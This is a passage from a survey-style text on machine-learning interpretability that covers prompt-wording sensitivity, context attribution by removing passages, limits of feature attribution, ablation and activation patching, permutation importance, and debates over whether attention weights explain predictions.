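The full set of thirteen models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In one comparison of eleven models, the rule "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs and moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth. Five human annotators unanimously agreed that two of the wordings both required exactly N words, yet compliance still differed by 12.2 points, so misleading instructions can't explain the whole effect. The answers were very short, though, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off. A model that can draft and count before it answers might do better. The direction of the effect also depended on the task, since the "avoid" wording worked best when models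 had to produce a strict data format instead of a word count.

Thakur and colleagues report a much larger drop. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a sample of school mathematics problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% if it had to get the original and every rewording right. That standard is very demanding, because the experiments used about 20 rewordings per problem on average. A model with a 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions, independently, would solve all of them only 36% of the time. The result therefore shows that many problems the model solves have at least one rewording that makes it fail, but its accuracy on a typical rewording could still be high. The eight models tested were fairly small, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and nobody checked the rewordings against human judgment.

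The effect of format also depends on the length of the input. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) presented the same invented facts as plain text, prose, bullet points or a table. Recall was close to perfect in all four formats when the text was short. At 128,000 tokens, one model's recall differed by 48 percentage points between the best and worst formats. No format was best for every model and length.

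On some tasks, stronger models appear to change their decisions less when the prompt is reworded. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) measured how well a model's decisions agree across prompt wordings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.76 and GPT-5 scored 0.75, compared with 0.39 and 0.05 for two weaker models. But Qwen-2 VL, an older open model, scored highest at 0.80, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

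Training data can also affect how a model responds to a changed input. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reformatted 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction tasks on which Tülu3, an open model, had trained. Those tasks call for very short answers. Tülu3 wrote 70% less on the reformatted questions, often skipping its reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed.

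### Removing passages from the context

Many systems give a language model documents to read before it answers. Removing a passage and rerunning the model can show whether the answer depended on it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, keep the model's original response R fixed and measure how probable the model finds it after the removal. For a question Q, a context C and a passage s_i, the effect is

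log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s_i, Q)

If removing a passage lowers the probability of the response from 0.2 to 0.05, the passage's effect is log 4, or about 1.4. This measure identifies passages that *caused* the response, whether or not they support it. For example, if the model misread a sentence and drew a false conclusion, removing that sentence should make the conclusion less likely, but a search for supporting evidence would find nothing.

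Removing passages one at a time takes one run per passage, so long documents need many runs. ContextCite instead keeps or drops each sentence at random, records the probability of the original response, and repeats this a few dozen times. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability (on a logit scale, which has no upper or lower limit) from which sentences were present. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. The remaining coefficients are the attribution scores. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough to identify two sentences that accounted for most of the response.

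Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation needed, for example by reusing some of it between runs or testing removals on a smaller model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) works out how many model calls in total are enough to approximate the effect of removing each passage individually, provided the model's responses are sufficiently stable.

Using less compute per run doesn't help when the removal is uninformative. Suppose two articles state the date of an election. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the date, so one-at-a-time removal gives both articles a score of zero. Random subsets do better, since about a quarter of them leave out both articles. But if the model memorised the date in training, it can give the same answer without any context.

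*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts one-at-a-time removal to separate the two sources. It converts the positive effects into shares. If a passage's share is at least average, the method attributes the passage's content to the context, and otherwise to the model's own knowledge. This rule would attribute the content of the two election articles to the model's own knowledge.

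*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removal effects reveal where a claim came from, measured by AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and removing the entire context scored between 0.62 and 0.75. ContextCite, tested on one model, scored 0.51, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Removal tests whether the model needed a passage to produce the claim, so it can miss passages that the model used but didn't need.

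### Why attribution scores can't replace a rerun

An attribution method gives each input variable a score for its contribution to the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large class of these methods, using the scores to predict the effect of changing an input can be no better than guessing. For example, income can have a positive score even though more income would not raise the prediction, or a score of zero even though changing it would affect the prediction.

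The theorem concerns methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores for all the input variables add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over some baseline data:

φ_1 + … + φ_p = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, the score for a variable depends only on that variable's own function. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. (Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case in question.)

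There are also two assumptions about the setting. The first is that the variable can take values on both sides of its current value, and that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighborhood the user is asking about. The second is that the model could come from a class rich enough that any behavior within the neighborhood can occur with many different behaviors outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this because they can represent functions made of several straight pieces.

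The proof builds two models that behave differently near the current case but have the same score. A loan model with only one input, income, illustrates this. The applicant earns $50,000 and the baseline is an income of $0.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $40,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $50,000 (applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $60,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

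Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both models. Yet a raise of $10,000 helps the applicant under model A and hurts under model B, so someone who sees only the 0.3 can't tell which model produced it. The same construction works for any pair of local behaviors, because one can always change the function far from the applicant to give both models the same attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because if a model ignores all the other variables, the attribution for income is the same as in the one-variable case.

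The theorem applies to any rule that uses the score to decide whether the model is falling near x. The rule's lowest chance of answering "falling" among models that are falling is never greater than its highest chance of answering "falling" among models that are rising. A coin flip makes the two chances equal, so no rule has a better guarantee than a coin flip.

That is a worst-case result, and trained models might rarely look like model B, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, such as taking the slope, sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets.

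The theorem has exceptions. If the model is linear, the scores do reveal what an edit will do, and for a sufficiently tiny edit the slope is reliable. Nor does it show that the scores are wrong. In the loan example, 0.3 is an accurate answer to the question of how far the prediction is from the baseline, which just isn't the applicant's question. (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit: when input variables are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once.)

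### What direct perturbation costs

Rerunning the model with an income of $60,000 distinguishes model A from model B immediately. The rerun measures the quantity in question, so it needs no assumption about how the model behaves elsewhere. The price is that each run answers for only one setting, and broader questions need more runs:

| Question | Model runs |
|---|---|
| What if this applicant earned $60,000? | 1 |
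| How does the score change over ten incomes? | 10 |
| What is the average of that curve over 500 people? | 5,000 |
| What does each of 98 sentences do when removed alone? | 98 |

Showing that a variable has *no* effect nearby is harder, because there might be a narrow bump between the values the user tried. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the cost for models whose slope never exceeds a limit L. If the output departs from its usual value by at least ε somewhere within a range of length δ, the slope limit forces the bump to be about 2ε/L wide. A random edit then hits it with a probability of 2ε/(Lδ), and n random edits find it with a probability of

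1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each edit has a 40% chance of hitting the bump, so the chance that at least one of five edits hits it is 92%. There are no false alarms, because editing a variable the model doesn't use never changes its output.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that can change together. For ten variables, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case. Some perturbation methods, such as learning which parts of an image to mask, need fewer runs and often work well in practice, but it isn't known which questions they are guaranteed to answer correctly.

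## What replaces a removed word or component

When a user removes a word or component to test whether a prediction depends on it, some *replacement value* has to take its place, because each step of the model's computation uses numbers from the step before. The measured effect depends on which value is used.

The toy classifier gives "not good film" a score of −2 and a 0.12 probability of being positive. Here are three ways to remove "not":

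| Removal | Calculation | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word and rescale the other attention weights | 5 × (0.67 × 2 + 0.33 × 0) | 6.67 | 0.999 |
| Set its contribution to zero | 5 × (0 + 0.8 + 0) | 4 | 0.982 |
| Give it the mean of the three word values, −0.33 | 5 × (−0.13 + 0.8 + 0) | 3.33 | 0.966 |

All three methods flip the prediction and give similar probabilities, but the score rises by 8.67, 6 or 5.33. Deletion has the largest effect because it also gives "good" more attention. The mean has the smallest because it includes the −3 for "not", which pulls it below zero, so the replacement keeps a little of the word's negative value. Each method compares the review with a different alternative, so none of the three results is the true effect of "not".

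The same problem arises when researchers remove components inside a network. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers who remove input variables and those who remove components use essentially the same technique, although the two groups mostly work separately.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

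*Zero ablation* replaces a component's output with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Suppose a neuron's output is between 9 and 11 on every input, and the later layers have adapted to a value near 10. Setting the output to zero could ruin the prediction even if the variation between 9 and 11 carries no information.

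*Mean ablation* uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, which would be about 10 here. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into this average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, which tests whether the model depends on the output at all. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, which tests whether the output needs to vary with the input. The mean can be an odd value too. A neuron that outputs 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5, which it never produces.

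*Resample ablation* replaces the component's value with the one it had on another input, drawn at random. The component really does produce such values, and the ablation tests how much the prediction changes when they carry information about the wrong input. In the toy classifier, replacing the value of "not" with that of a random word from the same review gives a score of −2, 8 or 4. The average score is 3.33, the same as with the mean value. The average probability is 0.70, compared with 0.966 with the mean value, because resampling applies the sigmoid to each score before averaging.

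### Patching from a contrasting input

*Patching* also uses a real internal state, but takes it from an input chosen for contrast. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one state, such as one layer's output at one word, with the saved version. If the model's prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that state carries information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats this for the other states. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, notes that research experiments cover many layers, positions and prompt pairs rather than a single patch.

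Patching measures the effect of using one input rather than another, so the contrasting prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model represents the language. Replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" would reveal components that distinguish the two politicians, but it would miss components that determine that the answer must be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

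What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Putting a state from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether the original state was *necessary* for the answer, while putting the original state into the altered run tests whether it was *sufficient* to restore the answer. Suppose the answer requires both component A and component B. Disrupting either one breaks the answer, so the necessity test finds both, but restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, so the sufficiency test finds neither. If A or B alone is enough, the sufficiency test finds both and the necessity test finds neither. A patch that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant, unless the researcher has tried both directions.

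A patch can also be partial. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replace a component's output with a blend:

α × (its own value) + (1 − α) × (its value on the contrasting input)

Gradient descent optimizes the proportions for all components together, so the components can be ranked without a separate run for each. All of this requires a suitable contrasting input, which may not exist for open-ended tasks.

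### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from a different question: how well could the model have done on a task without this component? They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input. *Spoofing* is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state it never met in training. Only deletion should count towards a component's importance, so they look for the replacement that spoofs least:

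a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(f(x with the component set to a), f(x))

L measures how far the ablated prediction is from the original one, and the average is over the inputs in the task. Because a* is the same for every input, it can't carry information about any particular one. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage. This includes random replacements, because their damage is an average over constants and so can't be lower than that of the best constant. Any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond that of a* must therefore be spoofing.

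Two reviews, "not good film" and "very good film", can illustrate this with the toy classifier. Let "very" have a learned value of +1 and the same attention score as "not". The original probabilities are then 0.12 and 0.998. The table shows the effect of replacing the first word's value with a constant in both reviews. Damage is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

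| Replacement | Value | Probability for both reviews | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.98 | 1.59 |
| Mean | −1 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Optimal | −1.88 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Without the first word, the classifier cannot tell the reviews apart. Replacing that word with the optimal value produces an uncertain prediction, while replacing it with zero produces a confident positive prediction that is badly wrong for one of the reviews.

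Li and Janson tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage that the older methods measured on this task therefore came from spoofing.

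The optimal value has no formula, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate important components, starts from the mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 training steps. Optimal ablation can also miss a component that the model needs. If the component has the same output on every input in the task, the optimal constant is that output, so the ablation has no effect. This could easily happen with a narrow task. Zero ablation would show that the model depends on the component.

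### When the choice changes the finding

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of corrupting the input could lead to different conclusions about which components matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the choice of replacement values can also affect conclusions about circuits, which are sets of components that together produce some behavior. Circuits had a small advantage on the kind of input they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation, and it reversed in two models under zero ablation. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled values, not to real specialisation.

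*Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaces the values of removed components with values from an altered prompt. Switching to mean ablation reduced the accuracy of two models' circuits for one task to zero, while a third model's circuit still scored 0.92. But the choice of replacement doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how a model learns from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the attention heads responsible made the model give ordinary sums 100% of the time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each case.

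*Circuit Condensation* states its replacement rule and uses the same one in every comparison of circuit sizes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. Both are good practice and add little work compared with the original experiments. When two replacements give different results, the finding may still be sound, but the researcher has to say which of the questions above it answers.

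### Inputs that no real case has

A replacement value can be ordinary on its own but clash with the rest of the input. To measure the importance of a column in a table, researchers often shuffle it, so that each case gets another case's value, and record how much the model's error rises. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019; 2021 version with Zhou) object that this makes the model predict for combinations unlike anything in its training data. For example, if a table has columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be listed as pregnant. The individual curves and partial dependence curves described earlier have the same problem.

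Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the output was a weighted sum of ten input variables plus a little noise. The first five variables all had a weight of 1, but the first two were strongly correlated. In random forests and neural networks trained on these data, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a variable with a weight of 1.2. A random forest predicts by averaging training cases that resemble the input. If the first variable is high and the second is low, no training case is close, so the forest averages cases that are far away. The order was correct for linear models, which extend the same straight line everywhere.

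*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case from a regression model of Boston house prices. Shuffling the variable for land zoned for large plots raised the mean squared error by about 220, although guessing the average price for every house would give an error of only about 84. When the shuffling was restricted to realistic combinations, the increase fell to 0.72. SHAP also combines values from different cases. To explain a predicted price of $6,000 for one house, it used a prediction of minus $1 million. The problem was much smaller with a random forest trained on the same data.

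A common replacement for a removed word is a special mask token. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes a hypothetical language model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask, which never appeared in the sentiment data, so the prediction depends largely on the model's random initial weights and the designer's choices. The explanation therefore partly reflects these factors, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

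Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words, using the model's remaining accuracy to gauge how familiar the altered texts were to it. Using the mask token and stopping other words from attending to the removed one worked best. Zeroing the word's vector was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than masking, and filling the gap with plausible words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. The last result is hard to interpret, because accuracy would also fall if the new word read naturally but changed the meaning, as might happen if a language model filled the gap before "good film" with "very".

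### Internal states the model never reaches

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal states than zero or mean ablation does. A patched state can still be abnormal, because a patch often replaces only part of a state, and the old and new parts may never normally occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues prove this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose a model's states for one class consist of two numbers each and fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first number from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, so it lies outside the circle. With enough patches, some patched states will fall outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

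An unnatural state is harmless if its unusual features don't affect the later layers. It can mislead if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. In a small example by Grant and colleagues, three units feed into a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit but never the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to two states from class B switches both to class A, as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. But in one of them only the third unit is active, so the model reached class A through a pathway that it doesn't use for natural inputs from that class.

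An unnatural state can also have no visible effect in one context but change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how far their patches push the model from its natural states, and to test each patch in several contexts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, automates part of this by flagging patched states that are far from a component's usual ones. It classes a flagged state as harmless if the patch has less than 10% of the original effect, and otherwise as "pernicious". This rule is crude, because a large effect may be genuine and a state with no effect in one context might still change the answer in another.

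### Whether replacements should respect correlations

One answer to the objection is to draw replacements from values that realistically occur alongside the rest of the case. Borgonovo and colleagues recommend this for tabular data. They predict each variable from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. They do this on a scale based on each variable's rank order, which keeps the new values within the observed range. For a model that predicts perfectly, the resulting importance is twice the numerator of the total Sobol index.

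The restriction changes what the importance score measures. In a simulation like Hooker and Mentch's, the true importance of the first variable falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with the second rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight stays at 1. The lower score correctly measures what the variable adds to the information in the others, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the output responds to the variable.

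Another option is to retrain the model. Hooker and Mentch suggest dropping or shuffling a variable, training a new model and comparing the errors. In data on bike rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining, presumably because other variables carried much the same information. Retraining shows whether a model can predict well without the variable, but not whether the existing model uses it. Hase and colleagues instead include extra copies of the texts with 50% to 95% of the words removed in the original training data, so that the model has already been trained on texts with gaps. This improved accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points, lowered it on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average, and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. However, this method can't be used to explain a model that is already in use.

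Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that replacements shouldn't preserve correlations between inputs, because a program's inputs cause its output regardless of how the things they describe are related in the world, and anyone can change one input without changing the others. Their example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with data in which the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The model ignores x₂. But if replacements for x₁ have to be realistic, they must equal x₂, so x₂ alone determines the prediction. When both inputs are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and SHAP gives each input half the credit, 0.25. With independent replacements, x₂ correctly gets zero.

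This argument is convincing as an account of what the model computes, and it makes independent replacement the better test of whether a model uses a variable at all. But it doesn't resolve Hooker and Mentch's objection. Their forests did respond to the shuffled variables as the scores indicated, but largely in combinations that real cases don't have. Whether those combinations matter depends on how the input changes. A loan applicant who lies about their income changes only that input, however odd the resulting combination. If the applicant finds a better-paid job, their savings and debts will probably change too, so editing income alone could give a misleading estimate of the new score.

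## Editing attention weights in text networks

The attention weights in a sentence add up to 1, so changing one means changing at least one other. When a user raises the weight of one word, the effect depends on which other words' weights are lowered.

The toy classifier gives "not good film" a score of −2. Suppose someone raises the attention weight of "good" from 0.4 to 0.6. The usual way to make room is to scale the other weights down in proportion, so "not" and "film" divide the remaining 0.4 in their old ratio of two to one:

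| Word | Old weight | New weight | Learned value | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.4 | 0.27 | −3 | −0.8 |
| good | 0.4 | 0.6 | +2 | +1.2 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The products now add up to 0.4, so the score is +2 and the probability of "positive" rises from 0.12 to 0.88. The edit flips the prediction without changing the review or the learned parameters. The score would have been 0 if the extra 0.2 had come entirely from "film", and +3 if it had come entirely from "not".

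Proportional scaling has the advantage of matching a change the classifier could have learned. Raising the learned attention score of "good" from 0.69 to 1.50 would produce the same three weights.

### NLIZE

In 2017, Lee, Shin and Kim presented an early tool for making such edits in machine translation. According to *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), its users could change either the attention weights or the probabilities in the beam search, which extends several partial translations at once. Only the attention edit changes what the network computes at that step. Changing a search probability affects which words the software picks, much like the temperature setting described earlier.

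*NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to natural language inference. In this task, a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "A boy ate an apple" entails "A kid ate fruit", but its relation to "A boy ate a Fuji apple" is neutral because the apple could have been another variety.

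NLIZE uses the decomposable attention model from 2016 (PRAXA wrongly calls it a convolutional network). An encoder first adapts pretrained word vectors to the task. The attention stage then compares every word in the premise with every word in the hypothesis and produces a matrix of attention weights. Each row shows how one premise word's attention is divided among the hypothesis words, so the row adds up to 1. Finally, a classifier combines these weights with the word vectors and gives each label a probability.

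Clicking a cell of the matrix opens a slider for that attention weight. As the user moves the slider, NLIZE rescales the row so that its weights still add up to 1. The prediction appears as a point in a triangle with one label at each corner, so the user can see the point move even when the predicted label stays the same.

To help users find pairs worth investigating, NLIZE replaces nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It changes one word at a time, in only one of the two sentences. A pair's stability score is the share of altered versions that keep the original prediction:

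stability = altered pairs with the same predicted label / all altered pairs

If 80 of 100 altered pairs keep the label, the stability is 0.8. Liu and colleagues computed this score for about 10,000 sentence pairs, and they warn that it is unreliable for pairs with fewer than ten altered versions. Stability differed sharply between correct entailment predictions and correct predictions of the other two labels, partly because a synonym can be slightly broader or narrower than the original word. That is enough to break an entailment, so a changed label is not always an error. WordNet also supplies some obscure synonyms, and NLIZE cannot check whether the altered sentence makes sense. The companion paper adds paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back.

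### Two edited alignments

In one unstable pair, the premise described a very young child making a snowball in a large pile of snow. The hypothesis was the same sentence without "very young", so the premise entailed it. When NLIZE replaced "pile" with "heap" in the hypothesis, the prediction changed to neutral. The attention matrix showed that the network had not aligned "heap" with "pile". A user corrected the alignment by hand, but this moved the prediction only to the boundary between neutral and entailment, so poor alignment explains at most part of the error. Liu and colleagues suspect that the encoder or the word vectors don't represent the two words as similar enough.

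In another pair, the premise was "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" and the hypothesis was "A woman is drinking green tea". The correct label is neutral, but the network predicted entailment. The matrix aligned the two occurrences of "green", although one describes a jacket and the other tea. Setting that single alignment to zero changed the prediction to neutral.

The second edit is good evidence that this error depended on the alignment. But rescaling the row also strengthened the links between the premise's "green" and other words, which may have contributed to the change. Zeroing an unrelated cell for comparison would have shown whether any disturbance of this size flips the prediction. Liu and colleagues also take the case as a sign that grammatical information could improve such networks, since a grammatical analysis attaches the two words to different nouns. Testing this idea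 would require more than one sentence pair.

A network can also align words strangely and still predict correctly. Given a premise about a couple taking a break from bicycling and a hypothesis about sisters sitting next to their bikes, the network aligned "taking" with "next" but correctly predicted neutral.

### Correcting a label

NLIZE also lets the user drag a wrong prediction to the correct label. The software then searches for new learned parameters W′ that produce this label without moving far from the original parameters W:

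minimise C × J(W′) + ‖W′ − W‖₂

J is the network's error on this pair, given the label the user chose. The other term is the size of the parameter change. A larger C gives matching the chosen label more weight relative to keeping the change small. This method applies goal seeking to learned parameters, so the change affects every later input. A small change is less likely to damage other predictions, but it still can.

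The user can let the search change one, two or all three of the stages, which gives seven combinations. Liu and colleagues tried all seven on a pair that the network had labelled entailment but that should have been neutral. Six of them moved the prediction almost all the way to neutral. The search that could change only the attention stage failed to produce the correct label.

The language researchers who worked with the tool explained this by saying that attention combines word meanings but doesn't create new ones. This is plausible because attention computes weighted averages of the vectors it receives, so changing the weights can't add information that those vectors lack. However, the test used just one sentence pair, and in the green tea example, changing one attention weight was enough.

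The evaluation of NLIZE was limited. Two language researchers helped design the tool over about seven months, and Liu and colleagues then collected feedback from nine other people. Four visualization researchers watched a demonstration, and five doctoral students in language processing each used the tool for 30 minutes. The study had no control group working without NLIZE and didn't measure whether users came to understand the network better. All the participants found the tool convenient for exploring hypotheses. One student found a pair whose wrong prediction didn't change even after he forced the correct alignment. According to the companion paper, some students thought people without a deep understanding of the model might need more guidance.

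### Does attention explain a prediction?

People often display attention weights as a heatmap, with the most heavily weighted words in the darkest color, and treat those words as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. Most of their networks had a recurrent encoder, which reads the text in both directions and produces one internal state per word. A single attention layer then averages these states.

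They first checked whether attention agrees with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, or slope, of the output with respect to the word, and the other was the change in the output after deleting the word. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Its average varied between datasets:

| Comparison | Encoder | Range of averages |
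|---|---|---|
| Attention and gradients | Recurrent | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Attention and deletion | Recurrent | 0.05 to 0.44 |
| Attention and gradients | Each word separately | 0.48 to 0.84 |

The difference between encoders suggests that agreement was often poor because a recurrent encoder mixes information from the whole text into the state at each word. A large attention weight at "waste" means that the network relies on the state at that position, which may carry information from many other words.

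Jain and Wallace edited the attention weights and held everything else fixed. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions barely changed, even when the original attention had been concentrated on a few words. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006.

They also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of about 0.69. For many texts, the difference was close to this maximum. In the film review, the new weights moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

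The toy classifier also has such alternatives. For example, weights of 0.13 for "not", 0 for "good" and 0.87 for "film" give the same score of −2. A heatmap of these weights would highlight "film", even though it is the only word with a learned value of zero.

There were exceptions, such as hospital records, where changing the attention altered many predictions that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few specific words indicate the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients and deletion are not a ground truth, and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights their search found.

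### Removing attention until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention identifies the important states among those that enter the attention layer. This is a weaker requirement than identifying the important words in the original text. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and reran only the final classification step. Without rescaling, the averaged state would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, which is the problem with unnatural internal states described earlier.

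Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers. Removing the state with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two states' weights tended to be close. But removing the top state rarely changed the final decision, even in networks that divided their attention among ten or fewer sentences, partly because several sentences can each contain enough information for the right answer.

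Serrano and Smith therefore removed states one at a time until the decision changed. A good ranking of importance should change it after few removals. Ranking states by attention weight often took fewer removals than random order, but ranking them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight usually took fewer still. In ten of the 16 networks whose encoders mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In networks without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

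These results are harder to dismiss than the shuffling experiment, because they compare attention with another ranking on the same task. They show that attention is a poor way to find a small set of states that the decision depends on, though it did better than chance.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but rejected the conclusion drawn from the edited weights. They objected that a trained part of the network computes attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had cut that part out and chosen new weights separately for each text. They also argued that an alternative explanation doesn't make the original one false. In a review of 179 words, there are many ways to average the 179 states and get the same single number.

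The toy classifier supports the first objection, because the alternative weights work for one review but not for reviews in general. To give "film" 87% of the attention in "not good film" and "good" almost none, the classifier would need different learned attention scores. Those scores would also give "film" nearly all the attention in "good film", so the probability of "positive" would fall from 0.999 to about 0.5.

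Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran on recurrent networks with two possible answers.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests a network that is forced to give every word the same attention. This hardly mattered on two collections of news articles. On one of them, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The paper drops both collections because a network that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its predictions. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

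They also retrained the network from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights were quite stable for short film reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less surprising.

Another test gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbors. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The last test trained a complete second network, an "adversary", to match the first one's predictions while paying attention to different words. Its training objective was

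difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention different. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this had to produce one set of learned parameters for all the texts. It succeeded to some extent. On long film reviews, one adversary was as accurate as the original and its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average, although the average divergence in attention was 0.405. That is a considerable difference, but well short of the maximum of 0.69.

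Wiegreffe and Pinter then used adversarial weights to guide the simpler network, with these F1 scores:

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
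| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

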